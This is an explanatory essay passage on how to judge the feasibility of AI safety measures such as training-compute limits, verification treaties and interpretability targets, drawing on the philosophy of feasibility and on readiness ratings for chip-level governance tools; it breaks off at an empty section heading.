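# How to judge whether an AI safety measure is feasible: technical possibility, success if tried, and the chance that anyone tries

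## What it means to call an AI safety measure feasible

AI safety measures are rules, agreements and research goals meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many of them, including legal caps on the computation used to train a model, targets for how well a developer must understand a model before releasing it, and treaties to halt the most advanced work altogether. People often conclude that such a proposal is feasible or infeasible, but they seldom say what they mean by that. Two people can disagree about whether a treaty is feasible and both be right, if one means that it would hold if governments made the effort and the other means that governments will never make the effort.

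Political philosophers began to study feasibility in its own right around the time of *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007). In that paper, the economist Brennan and the philosopher Southwood proposed that an action is feasible for those who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's later survey of the field, reports an "explosion of interest" in the years that followed. The usual cases were basic income, open borders and the end of global poverty. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* begins with older ones. Someone might have asked a few centuries ago whether the emancipation of slaves was feasible, or fifty years ago whether equality for women was, and both have since proved feasible.

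The same ambiguity now appears in disputes over AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would do much of what Amodei rejects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects AI far beyond human ability to be catastrophic if it comes soon. They believe their treaty would be technically sufficient today but that the political will for it does not exist. The two sides therefore agree if "infeasible" means that no government will try, but disagree if it means that the treaty would fail even with governments behind it.

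### The terms of the example

A legal cap on training compute is a good test case because its parts are easy to tell apart. Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, sets out two ways to estimate the total, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time. For example, a thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10^14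 useful operations a second will reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

A compute limit forbids training above a stated number of FLOP or attaches duties to it. The European Union's AI Act takes the second, milder approach. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can change that threshold. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Scher and colleagues drafted a much stricter treaty, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

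Limits of this kind depend on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping a rule. Parties can use inspectors in data centres, satellite images and records of chip production. Scher and colleagues put verification at the centre of their treaty because they expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding chips.

Interpretability research, a very different safety measure, explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers need it because nobody writes that behaviour line by line. It comes from hundreds of billions of weights or more that are set during training, and even the people who built the model understand little of the result. A company might adopt an interpretability target by promising, for example, not to release a model until its researchers can tell from the weights whether the model is prone to deceive.

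Whether a measure is feasible can also depend on who is supposed to act. Brennan and Southwood count collective bodies, such as the Australian government and Wal-Mart, as agents. In AI, the agents are mainly the companies that train models, the legislatures that pass laws, and the states that sign and enforce treaties. A company could cap its own training next week, but it has no power to cap a rival's. In a June 2026 report summarised by Fudan University, Anthropic made the similar point that one laboratory pausing alone achieves much less than laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification.

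### Four questions about one limit

A safety measure is technically possible if it breaks no law of logic or nature and the tools it needs exist or could exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines only this question for a proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten say enforcers must track newly made chips, watch the chips in known data centres, and find hidden chips. They expect tracking and watching to work, but they expect hidden chips to become harder to find as the limit falls, because smaller sites will be large enough to break it. Their findings are good evidence about the tools but tell us almost nothing about the politics, because they leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they warn may limit enforcement sooner than the technical ones.

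Suppose next that the United States and China sign the treaty, pay for the inspectors and sincerely try to carry it out. The probability that they would succeed is the measure's conditional success, which can be low even when every necessary tool exists. Brennan and Southwood give the example of an untrained person attempting a delicate brain operation. No law of nature rules out success, but the attempt would almost certainly fail. A treaty could fail because one party conceals a data centre, a state outside the agreement builds its own, or inspections leak commercial secrets and a signatory withdraws.

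An estimate of how likely a measure is to succeed if tried means little without a definition of "carried out". For a treaty that sets a limit, the estimate may be fairly high if the definition requires only a ratified text and a working inspectorate. It would be much lower for the same treaty and signatories if the definition requires that nobody anywhere exceeds the limit for twenty years. "Trying" needs a definition too, since a minister's speech in favour of a treaty hardly counts as an attempt to make one.

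Whether those responsible will try at all is a separate question. Brennan and Southwood imagine a father too lazy to get up for his daughter's hockey game on a Saturday morning. Nothing prevents him from going, and he would get there if he tried, but he will almost certainly stay in bed. Scher and colleagues thought an attempt at the treaty was similarly unlikely, judging in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then, Amodei notes, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as of November 2026. A hotline is far short of a compute limit, but it is more than the two countries had before.

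The remaining question is whether the limit would lower the risk if it were in force. Scher and colleagues themselves report the main reason to doubt that their proposed number would. Better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. Over three years that compounds to a factor of 27, so a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Models would keep improving even if everyone obeyed the limit. This is why their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, which they admit is controversial. It is just as easy to invent a measure that does well on everything except effect. For example, a legislature could probably pass a ceiling of 10^30 FLOP with little opposition, but the law would change nothing because nobody trains at anything near that scale.

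For an interpretability target, the doubt is instead whether researchers can develop methods good enough to meet it. Some attempt is almost certain, because several AI companies already employ researchers on the problem.

### The chance that a measure goes ahead

Two of these quantities combine into a third, the chance of implementation, which is the probability that the measure is in fact carried out:

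P(carried out) = P(tried) × P(carried out | tried)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster sees a 0.1 chance that the United States and China attempt the treaty within five years, and a 0.6 chance that they succeed if they try. The chance of implementation is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%. Verification good enough to make success certain would raise it to 10%, and a campaign that doubled the chance of an attempt would raise it to 12%. A second forecaster who puts the chance of an attempt at 0.6 and the chance of success at 0.1 also arrives at 6%, but would spend the next dollar on inspection technology, while the first might well spend it on persuasion. Reporting only "6%" or "infeasible" hides this disagreement.

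The formula assumes that nothing succeeds without an attempt. The full probability includes another term, P(not tried) × P(carried out | not tried), which the formula sets to zero. This is reasonable for a statute or a treaty, because legislatures do not ban things by accident, but less so for other goals. Southwood suggests that democracy in Equatorial Guinea might come about only through the gradual evolution of institutions, with no single agent bringing it about. Similarly, an interpretability target could be met if a university group happened to publish a method that a company had promised to develop but neglected. In such cases the formula underestimates the probability.

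The chance that anyone tries a measure and its chance of success if tried are also linked. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that verification which lets permitted work continue would make governments more willing to adopt a limit, so a better tool may raise both chances. It is also easy to overlook that P(carried out | tried) describes the world in which the attempt happens. If governments would attempt a treaty only after a serious accident, those signing it would be frightened and probably more willing to accept inspectors than governments are today.

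Technical possibility affects P(carried out | tried). If the tools a measure needs cannot exist, that probability is zero, and so is the product. The formula does not include the effect the measure would have.

### Why the verdict carries weight

Calling a measure infeasible often implies that nobody has a duty to pursue it. This follows from a principle that Brennan and Southwood defend, "ought implies feasibility", which holds that an agent ought to do something only if it is feasible for that agent. The principle is stricter than the old maxim that "ought" implies "can". When it removes one duty, another may take its place. Someone who has carelessly missed the only flight to a friend's wedding in New Zealand, for example, no longer has a duty to attend, but now ought to call and apologise. Similarly, a government that cannot bring about a worldwide compute limit may owe its citizens something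 smaller, such as outside testing of the most capable models.

People tend to infer too much from the principle. It implies that governments have no duty to bring about an infeasible limit, but not that they ought to avoid pursuing it. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, adds that there can be a duty to pursue even an impossible goal if the pursuit does some good. For example, negotiators who fail to secure a treaty might still develop inspection methods that work.

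Whether a low chance of trying excuses someone from a duty depends on what "feasible" means. Under Brennan and Southwood's definition, it does not. The father can get to the hockey game, so his laziness does not cancel any duty to go. Likewise, a person who calls a compute limit infeasible because no government will try to impose one is predicting what governments will do, and that prediction does not excuse governments from any duty to try.

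Critics of the principle that "ought" implies "feasible" point to cases where agents make an action infeasible themselves. Brennan and Southwood take an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Adams promises to meet Brown at six but goes to a film at five, and by the time it starts, Adams is too far away to keep the promise. It seems far too generous to say that the obligation lapsed when the film began. The same problem could arise on a large scale in AI policy, because Scher and colleagues warn that chips grow harder to track the longer governments wait. A state that waited until tracking was hopeless could truthfully say that it was infeasible, but only because of its own delay. In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, Southwood works out one response in detail, which is to separate the "ought" of deciding what to do now from the "ought" of holding people to account, and to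 require only the first to respect feasibility. On this view, the state should plan around what it can still do, and others may go on blaming it for what it can no longer do.

People use the word "feasible" to assign blame, but also to predict what will happen and to choose between options. For the last two purposes, as Carey points out, it isn't enough to know how likely a measure is to succeed if tried. Activists deciding where to put their money also need to know how likely it is that anyone will try.

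Because "feasible" is used in so many ways, it is easy to misapply. Southwood lists some common mistakes. People judge a thing infeasible because it is unlikely, because they think it wrong, or because they have considered only a harder version of it without noticing, as when someone dismisses a carbon-neutral economy after considering only one without higher petrol prices. People can make the same last mistake about compute limits. An international limit with no foreign inspectors in data centres may well be infeasible, but that doesn't settle whether a limit with inspectors is.

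## The view that feasible means technically possible

On the simplest account, a measure is feasible if it is technically possible. A compute limit, for example, can be feasible even if no government wants one, and however poorly it would hold if governments tried to impose it.

The best reason to start with technical possibility is that no amount of will can overcome an impossibility. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, imagines a theory that requires people to travel faster than light to bring their leftovers to the world's starving before the food goes cold. A more generous public or a larger aid budget would not help. AI policy has more realistic cases. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical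 traces that separate permitted computations from prohibited ones. Even two governments that sincerely wanted to check on each other would need another tool.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, complains that policy writers refer to on-chip meters and "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them, at what cost or by when. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, because regulators who apply its threshold depend on the figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them. Ansari warns that laws written around missing tools are unenforceable and damage regulators' credibility, and would rather governments funded the research first.

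Another advantage of engineering questions is that people can answer them without agreeing about what is desirable. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) makes the general point that answers to questions about resources and technology do not depend on one's moral principles. A supporter and an opponent of compute limits can therefore agree on whether a chip can count its own operations. Good verification tools might also make political agreement easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that effective verification has helped bring about international agreements before.

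### What the binary test excludes

Philosophers have a precise version of this account. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), propose a binary test, which gives only a yes or a no. An agent's action to bring about an outcome, in given circumstances, is feasible only if it is compatible with every hard constraint. (They pair this with a scalar test, which compares outcomes by how probable success is for an agent who tries.) Lawford-Smith later put the binary test into symbols:

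BF(O) if and only if ∃A: P(O | A) > 0

Here O is the outcome, A is an action open to some agent, and ∃ means "there exists". An outcome is feasible in the binary sense (BF) if at least one available action gives it a chance above zero, whether that chance is 90% or one in a million.

Some hard constraints are permanent. Logic prevents a state from paying every citizen more than the average income, and physics prevents faster-than-light travel. Others are temporary, such as the limit on how much money a builder can raise for a project. Lawford-Smith also counts the lack of a technology that nobody has built yet as a temporary constraint. Hard constraints can also apply to one agent and not another. A person who speaks only English cannot hold a conversation in German tonight, but a neighbour who speaks German could.

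A verdict of "technically impossible" should therefore include a date and an agent. The lack of a working on-chip meter is a hard constraint on a treaty requiring one next month, but perhaps not on a treaty requiring one in 2036. Hamlin draws a related distinction between what is feasible absolutely and what is feasible relative to present knowledge. The laws of nature allowed space flight in the early twentieth century, but nobody knew how to do it yet.

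Soft constraints, by contrast, make success less likely but don't rule it out, so they don't affect the binary test. Lawford-Smith lists economic, institutional and cultural constraints, and adds the motivation of other people. Chip makers' profits, a legislature's voting rules and mistrust between the US and Chinese governments would all be soft constraints on a compute limit.

The philosopher David Wiens doubts that hard and soft constraints can be separated. He argues that money, institutions and motivation are finite too, so they also set hard limits. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that the same kind of resource can impose both kinds of constraint. A plan that needs infinite money is impossible, while American health care reform mainly faces hostile voters and interest groups, whom reformers could persuade or buy off. This reply seems right, and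 it applies to AI as well. The number of people who can examine a chip for tampering sets a hard limit on inspections this year, but a finance ministry's reluctance to train more of them is a soft constraint.

Wiens has a better point about goals that compete for the same resources, since two measures may each be possible alone but not together. Silva would assess each goal separately and consider combinations only when someone has to decide what to do. Otherwise, Silva argues, nobody could say whether they can bake a cake on Sunday without planning every other dish they like. Assessing goals separately works for baking but is riskier for verification, because several of the proposed tools would need the same small pool of chip designers.

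### How ready the tools are

Ansari examines those tools one at a time, in a survey of proposals published between 2022 and 2026 that merges the overlapping ones into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor chip activity, six verify developers' claims, and seven enforce rules.

Ansari rates the mechanisms with an adapted version of technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that engineers use to grade how developed a technology is, from a concept to a system in use. Ansari groups the nine levels into four ratings and chooses the more cautious rating where sources disagree. Ansari gives some mechanisms two ratings because an easy version is further along than a demanding one.

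| Rating | TRL | What exists | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or systems in use | Cloud billing records, export controls, inspections of data centres |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineering work remains, but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers, software that locates chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | A plausible design without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
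| Speculative | 1 | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Cloud billing records are the easiest case. Companies that rent out computing power already log the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn for billing. A regulator could start requesting these records almost at once. However, the records would not cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself, and a customer can spread its work across several providers.

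Workload classifiers are programs that infer from power use, network traffic and processor activity whether a customer is training an AI model. They have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari rates them as deployable, but only "in cooperative environments". Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and Ansari lowers the rating to near-term for detecting such customers.

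On-chip metering would build the count into the chip. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero without a fresh licence, the block stops the circuits it controls. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. A second design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it is easier to protect but becomes a single point of failure. A third reuses counters that the H100 already has. It is the cheapest and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest, because Nvidia meant those counters for debugging and people can reach them through the chip's firmware. No working prototype of a governance meter exists.

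Ansari's main finding is that the most demanding agreements need the least mature tools. A government that regulates its own companies can rely largely on billing records, identity checks and reporting rules. Rival states need evidence that does not depend on trust. On-chip metering and proof of training are among the mechanisms that would provide it, but both still require R&D. In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model's weights so that inspectors can rerun parts of the training and compare the results.

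The mismatch is only partial, though, because Ansari also considers physical inspection and power monitoring strong fits for a treaty, and both are available now. They are cruder, since inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time and a power reading alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. But a treaty that only has to locate the large clusters of chips is much closer to being ready than one that has to establish what the chips computed.

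The missing tools would also arrive late. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus about 4 years for chips containing them to become widespread enough. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can impose a new chip design only while a handful of manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that leverage to erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. The fastest schedule barely meets the pessimistic date, and the slowest misses it by roughly three years. After that leverage erodes, the meters would still be technically possible, but no small group of companies could put them into every chip.

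How good a meter has to be depends on who wants to defeat it, so Ansari considers three kinds of adversary:

- Companies that want to avoid fees or reports would mostly attack the software, for example by altering firmware. Existing protections such as signed firmware could, in principle, deal with this.
- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware, by reading secrets from a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage at the right moment. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against such attacks.
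- States could open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam. They could not do this to thousands of chips, so the greater danger is a back door that someone inserts at the design stage or in the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

Ansari concludes that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. For the first two groups, cheating has to leave them worse off than obeying would. For states, tampering has to leave evidence that inspectors can later find, roughly the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. These judgements are Ansari's own reading of published work, and secret research at chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

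### The untrained surgeon

The main objection to equating feasibility with technical possibility is that it counts far too much as feasible. The standard example is Brennan and Southwood's untrained brain surgeon. *The Concept of Feasibility* notes that such a person could make exactly the right movements by luck. Even so, no hospital would call the operation feasible. Southwood adds that nothing in logic or nature stops one person from winning ten lotteries in a day or single-handedly ending the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

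The surgeon example has a parallel in AI policy. Suppose a government with no chip designers orders its civil servants to produce a secure metering circuit by the spring. A correct design is among the drawings they could make, so they might produce it by chance.

Philosophers disagree about whether the binary test counts such cases as feasible. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, argues that an action is feasible only if those performing it know how to do it. The paper's example is an amateur who attempts open-heart surgery and gets lucky. Silva agrees about the example but thinks the binary test already excludes it. According to Silva, the test concerns what people can do intentionally, which for a task like surgery requires knowledge and skill. Silva distinguishes this from "simple ability", such as the ability of anyone with a die to throw a six.

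This repair is sensible, but it is hard to find in the original. In Lawford-Smith's thesis, Leon cannot pick the apples in an orchard because he uses a wheelchair. If going out for a beer gives him a 1% chance of coming by mechanical apple-picking equipment, Lawford-Smith counts picking all the apples as feasible for him. Lawford-Smith also notes that physics allows a minute chance that a dropped plate will fly sideways and land on a pile of cushions, so strictly speaking the hard constraints rule out almost nothing. Lawford-Smith proposes to ignore such events in practice, but admits that it is difficult to say how small a chance must be to be ignored. Silva concedes in a footnote that even a 0.001% chance of successful surgery is higher than zero. As long as the formula requires only a probability above zero, the lucky surgeon's success therefore counts as feasible.

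Lawford-Smith made the test weak on purpose, because a strict one might rule out very good outcomes that people could achieve. As a result, it is "unlikely to do much work". A proposal that fails the test can be ruled out, at least for the period in question. But a worldwide compute limit that every state signs next week would pass, so passing is a poor reason to expect a proposal to be carried out.

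### What a readiness rating assumes

Someone who thinks of feasibility as an engineering question can fairly reply that engineers use the word more strictly. Southwood notes that possibility does not come in degrees, but engineers rate technologies on a scale of readiness levels. These levels also reflect competence, since a technology reaches the upper ones only after someone has built a version that works. One lucky operation would not move amateur brain surgery up the scale, so the surgeon example is not an objection to readiness ratings. Ansari's three adversaries add opposition to the assessment. A readiness rating is therefore far more informative than the binary test.

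The ratings depend on what people are willing to do, which this account was supposed to leave out. *The Concept of Feasibility* recommends asking "holding fixed what?" whenever someone says that something is or is not feasible. A workload classifier is ready now if we assume that customers are not hiding anything. The estimate of 18 months to 4 years for on-chip metering assumes that leading chip firms do the development. It is therefore an estimate of how long the work would take if those firms tried, and the meters may never arrive if they decline.

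That assumption may not hold if governments intervene. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also expects hardware controls to take several years, but suggests that the US government could give Nvidia a defence contract for them and use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritise it. With some of the best chip designers in the world working on verification, the tool would presumably be available sooner, even though the physical limits would be the same.

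A rating of what exists today reflects past effort, although it does not depend on future effort in this way. On-chip metering may be at level 2 or 3 because it is very difficult, or because chip makers have had little commercial reason to build it. The rating would be the same either way. A government deciding where to spend money needs to know the reason, because funding would help much more if the obstacle is a lack of commercial interest.

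Remote disablement shows how easily technical and political feasibility get mixed up. A chip with this mechanism would slow down or stop if an authority refused to renew its licence. Ansari rates the mechanism as requiring R&D technically and as speculative politically, since many states would not let a foreign power switch off their computers. But "speculative" is defined as a concept without a clear way to build it, and engineers have a fair idea of what to build here. The political obstacle is getting consent from the states that would use the chips. A scale designed to rate technology measures that poorly, and Ansari acknowledges that the study does not model who would support or oppose each mechanism.

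The advice to settle the engineering first is therefore sound for permanent hard constraints. If a proposal conflicts with physics, it is better to find out before anyone negotiates a treaty. The advice is harder to follow for tools that require R&D. Engineers cannot tell whether a secure meter works until they have built one and attacked it, so governments would have to fund that work before knowing whether it would succeed. Ansari recommends funding the research now and, in the meantime, starting to agree on chip registries and common security standards.

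## The view that feasible means likely to succeed if tried

The timetable for on-chip meters assumes that chip makers will try to build them. Brennan and Southwood include a similar assumption in their definition of feasibility, which they reach by rejecting two simpler definitions.

One view is that feasible means possible. Besides the untrained surgeon, Brennan and Southwood give the example of a notoriously bad sport who has just lost a match. She could shake the winner's hand instead of punching the winner in the face without breaking any law of logic or nature, but they count the handshake as infeasible for her. Possibility is therefore too weak a test.

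The other view is that feasible means sufficiently likely to happen. That gives the right answer for the surgeon and the bad sport, but it wrongly counts the lazy father's going to the hockey game as infeasible. His going may be as improbable as the surgeon's success, yet it would not be difficult or require much sacrifice.

Both cases are improbable, the surgeon's because an attempt would probably fail and the father's because he probably won't try. Brennan and Southwood therefore define an action as feasible if it has a reasonable probability of success when tried, which sets a minimum level for conditional success. They claim only that this definition gives the right answers "in most of the troublesome cases", and they allow that feasibility may have no informative definition at all.

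In *Precis of Utopophobia*, the philosopher David Estlund (2020) says he will not dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. So the fact that a person or a society will not do something does not show that they cannot.

An earlier paper, *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011), gives a more exact test, which is that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. The word "tend" excludes luck, so nobody counts as able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck at the first attempt, even though anyone might happen to do it. The condition "not give up" matters because people abandon many projects that they could have finished. Someone who drops a language course after two weeks may still have been able to learn the language.

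### A cap that a government does not want

Southwood illustrates the conditional account with two policies that the Australian government is unlikely to carry out. The first is to process and resettle refugees in Australia instead of offshore. The government is strongly disposed not to try this, but it would succeed if it did. The second is to eradicate recreational drugs, which it could not do however hard it tried. On this account, only the first policy is feasible.

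A national compute limit can resemble the refugee policy. Suppose a government with several leading AI companies on its territory could ban training above a set number of FLOP and enforce the ban with existing billing records, reporting duties and inspections. Its ministers don't intend to propose a cap because they think it would slow the economy and help foreign rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance they try is 5% and the chance they succeed if they try is 80%. The chance of implementation is then only 4%, but the cap is still feasible on Brennan and Southwood's account because it would probably succeed if tried, and the government is choosing not to try.

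Refusing to impose the cap may be a good choice, since plenty of feasible policies are bad. Ministers who believe that a cap would do more harm than good can defend their refusal on that ground, but not by calling the cap infeasible. If the same government tried alone to stop large training runs worldwide, its position would be closer to that of the Australian government trying to eradicate drugs.

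Feasibility also depends on the agent. Lawford-Smith leaves out the motivation of the agent being assessed but counts everyone else's as part of the circumstances. On this view, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim, who will not lift the restrictions any time soon. Lawford-Smith adds that it would be foolish to rely on Kim's cooperation merely because he could give it. Similarly, a compute limit in the United States could be feasible for the American government but hardly feasible for a foreign government that wants one.

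Lawford-Smith leaves out an agent's own motivation mainly because including it would let agents "off the moral hook". Silva objects that this brings morality into a concept that Lawford-Smith had described as independent of what is desirable. The definition of a soft constraint does not include blame. Silva also leaves out motivation, but does so by defining ability so that an agent is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Reluctance to try does not reduce ability in this sense.

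Silva's argument is better for disputes over AI because people who disagree about whether governments ought to cap compute can use it to agree on whether they could. But the argument depends entirely on the claim that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried, which has faced serious objections.

### How likely is likely enough

Brennan and Southwood do not say how high a "reasonable" probability has to be. The threshold matters if an action must be feasible for anyone to have a duty to do it. If the threshold were 0.5, a government would have no duty to pursue a treaty with a 0.49 chance of success, but might have one if better inspections raised that chance to 0.51.

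The scalar test of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith avoids the cut-off by ranking outcomes according to their conditional success. Lawford-Smith later wrote it as a formula:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

SF(O) is the scalar feasibility of an outcome O, and max A is the action that gives O its best chance. If someone who wants to break a window could throw a brick at it or stare at it, the feasibility of breaking it is the chance that it breaks if they throw the brick. Suppose a government wants its companies to stay below a compute limit. Asking for voluntary pledges might have a 0.2 chance of achieving that, fines a 0.5 chance, and licences for data centres a 0.7 chance. The scalar feasibility of the outcome is 0.7, even if the government has only ever asked for pledges.

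On this view, feasibility does not depend on how much effort something takes. Lawford-Smith imagines Brett, who could stage his wife's favourite opera to try to save their marriage. It would take all his time and resources, but he has them, so the performance is feasible. Doubling one's money by betting it all on black at a casino takes little effort, but the chance of success is slightly less than half. Similarly, needing thousands of inspectors does not make a compute limit less feasible, provided the government can recruit them. The expense may still be a reason not to impose the limit.

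Ranking measures by feasibility helps people choose between them. Lawford-Smith points out that an outcome with low scalar feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be very good, and that one with high feasibility may not be worth the trouble. But a ranking alone cannot settle whether a duty lapses or which proposals to drop from discussion. Southwood observes that people normally don't count an infeasible idea as an option. Southwood's later account, *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, links feasibility to what is worth deliberating about.

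A single cut-off probability would be a poor guide to which measures deserve discussion. A treaty with a 0.3 chance of success may be a waste of time if a national law would do nearly as much good, but it may be the best option if every alternative is worse. It seems safer to report the probability itself. Anyone who needs a yes or no can then choose a threshold and justify it for that decision.

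### Making a measure feasible by acting first

What an agent can do later depends partly on what it does now, so Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish synchronic feasibility (what an agent can do at a given time) from diachronic feasibility (what it can become able to do). For example, Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese but could enrol in a class. Australians who have not registered cannot vote today, but it would be strange to say that voting in the next election is infeasible for them, since they need only fill in an online form.

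A compute limit may need similar preparation. A government with no chip registry and no trained inspectors cannot enforce a strict limit next month. If it can start building the registry and training inspectors now, a strict limit may be feasible for it in a few years.

Lawford-Smith worries that this idea could make too many things count as feasible. Every country could take steps now that would eventually end global poverty if other countries took similar steps. Ending poverty would then count as feasible, even though it is difficult to get every country to act together. Lawford-Smith proposes assessing one agent at a time and taking as given what the others will probably do. A government assessing its own path to an international limit should therefore not assume that its rivals will also train inspectors.

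David Wiens has objected that diachronic feasibility is incoherent, because if a series of steps leads from here to the outcome, the outcome is already feasible, though by a long and complicated route. Silva answers with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Many people changed their minds, but younger and more tolerant generations also replaced older ones. In 2017, 73% of Millennials were in favour, compared with 41% of the generation born between 1928 and 1945. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and became highly feasible only later.

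The example shows that chances of success can rise without anyone planning it. It answers Wiens less completely, because he criticized the binary test and Silva replies with a change in scalar feasibility. If some route to the outcome exists today, Wiens seems right that the later outcome passes the binary test today. Much of the disagreement disappears if a claim includes two dates, one for the first step and one for the outcome. If work starts now, a strict compute limit might be infeasible by next March but feasible by 2032.

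Another objection is that nobody can see far enough ahead to make such judgements. The political philosopher David Miller points out that people who take a first step towards justice cannot know whether their descendants will take the next one, and Wiens doubts that anyone can forecast large changes over the long term. Silva accepts this for periods of several centuries but not for a few decades. Legislators can pass "sunrise" laws, which take effect many years after they are adopted and so meet less resistance from current voters and businesses. Silva compares them to the French government's 2017 decision to ban the sale of petrol and diesel cars by 2040. It was unclear whether France would use a sunrise law, but Silva expected the ban to fail if it applied at once and to succeed if it applied 20 years later. Silva notes that sunrise laws work best where they are hard to repeal. They might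 achieve little in the United Kingdom, where a simple majority in the House of Commons can undo them.

A legislature could likewise adopt a compute limit now and bring it into force in five years. Companies might resist it less, and the regulator would have time to prepare. But delay has a drawback here that it doesn't have for cars. Governments that wait may lose their leverage over chip makers, as Ansari warns, whereas Lawford-Smith's Portuguese student loses only time by enrolling next year. Five years of AI progress may also be harder to forecast than a few decades of car sales, so Silva's confidence about decades does not apply to a compute limit.

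### What counts as trying

Suppose a legislature bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP but gives the regulator no money for inspectors. Within two years, several companies ignore the ban. Critics say the country tried a compute limit and failed, while supporters reply that it never really tried.

The disagreement affects the estimate as well as the history. Counting an unfunded statute as an attempt raises the chance of an attempt and lowers the chance of success if tried. The chance of implementation may be the same either way, but the cap will look infeasible if such a statute counts as an attempt and feasible if it doesn't.

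Lawford-Smith treats trying as a mental act, which is little help with a legislature, because observers have to infer its intentions from votes, budgets and orders. The scalar formula is more useful because it uses the best action available. If the legislature could have paid for inspectors, passing the law without them was not its best action, and was closer to staring at the window than to throwing the brick. Under Estlund's test, enforcement that begins and then lapses also falls short of the required attempt, because the legislature has given up.

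Supporters of a measure can abuse this definition. If "really trying" means doing whatever success requires, then any failure counts as not really trying, and the chance of success if tried is 100% by definition. Forecasters can avoid this by describing the attempt before they know the result and without mentioning success. For example, a national limit might count as tried once the legislature has passed it, funded an inspectorate for three years and authorised fines large enough to matter. Companies could still evade such a limit, so the estimate could turn out to be wrong.

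"Not giving up" needs the same care, because governments change. Suppose one administration enforces a limit and its successor repeals it. If the agent is the state, then the state gave up, and Estlund's test disregards the repeal. If the agent is the first administration, its successor is a different agent, and the risk of repeal lowers the chance that the limit will last. A forecast for a twenty-year limit should probably treat later governments as other agents, because otherwise it omits one of the main ways the limit could end.

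Another question is what to do when people will make only a half-hearted attempt. Estlund borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to agree to review a book and then write the review, but if he agrees, he will never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought not to agree. Estlund takes no side on that, but argues that a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do the first without the second. Similarly, a legislature might have a duty to pass a limit and enforce it, but no duty to pass one that it will not enforce. Such a law could do harm if careful companies obeyed it and reckless ones did not.

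### Agents who cannot bring themselves to try

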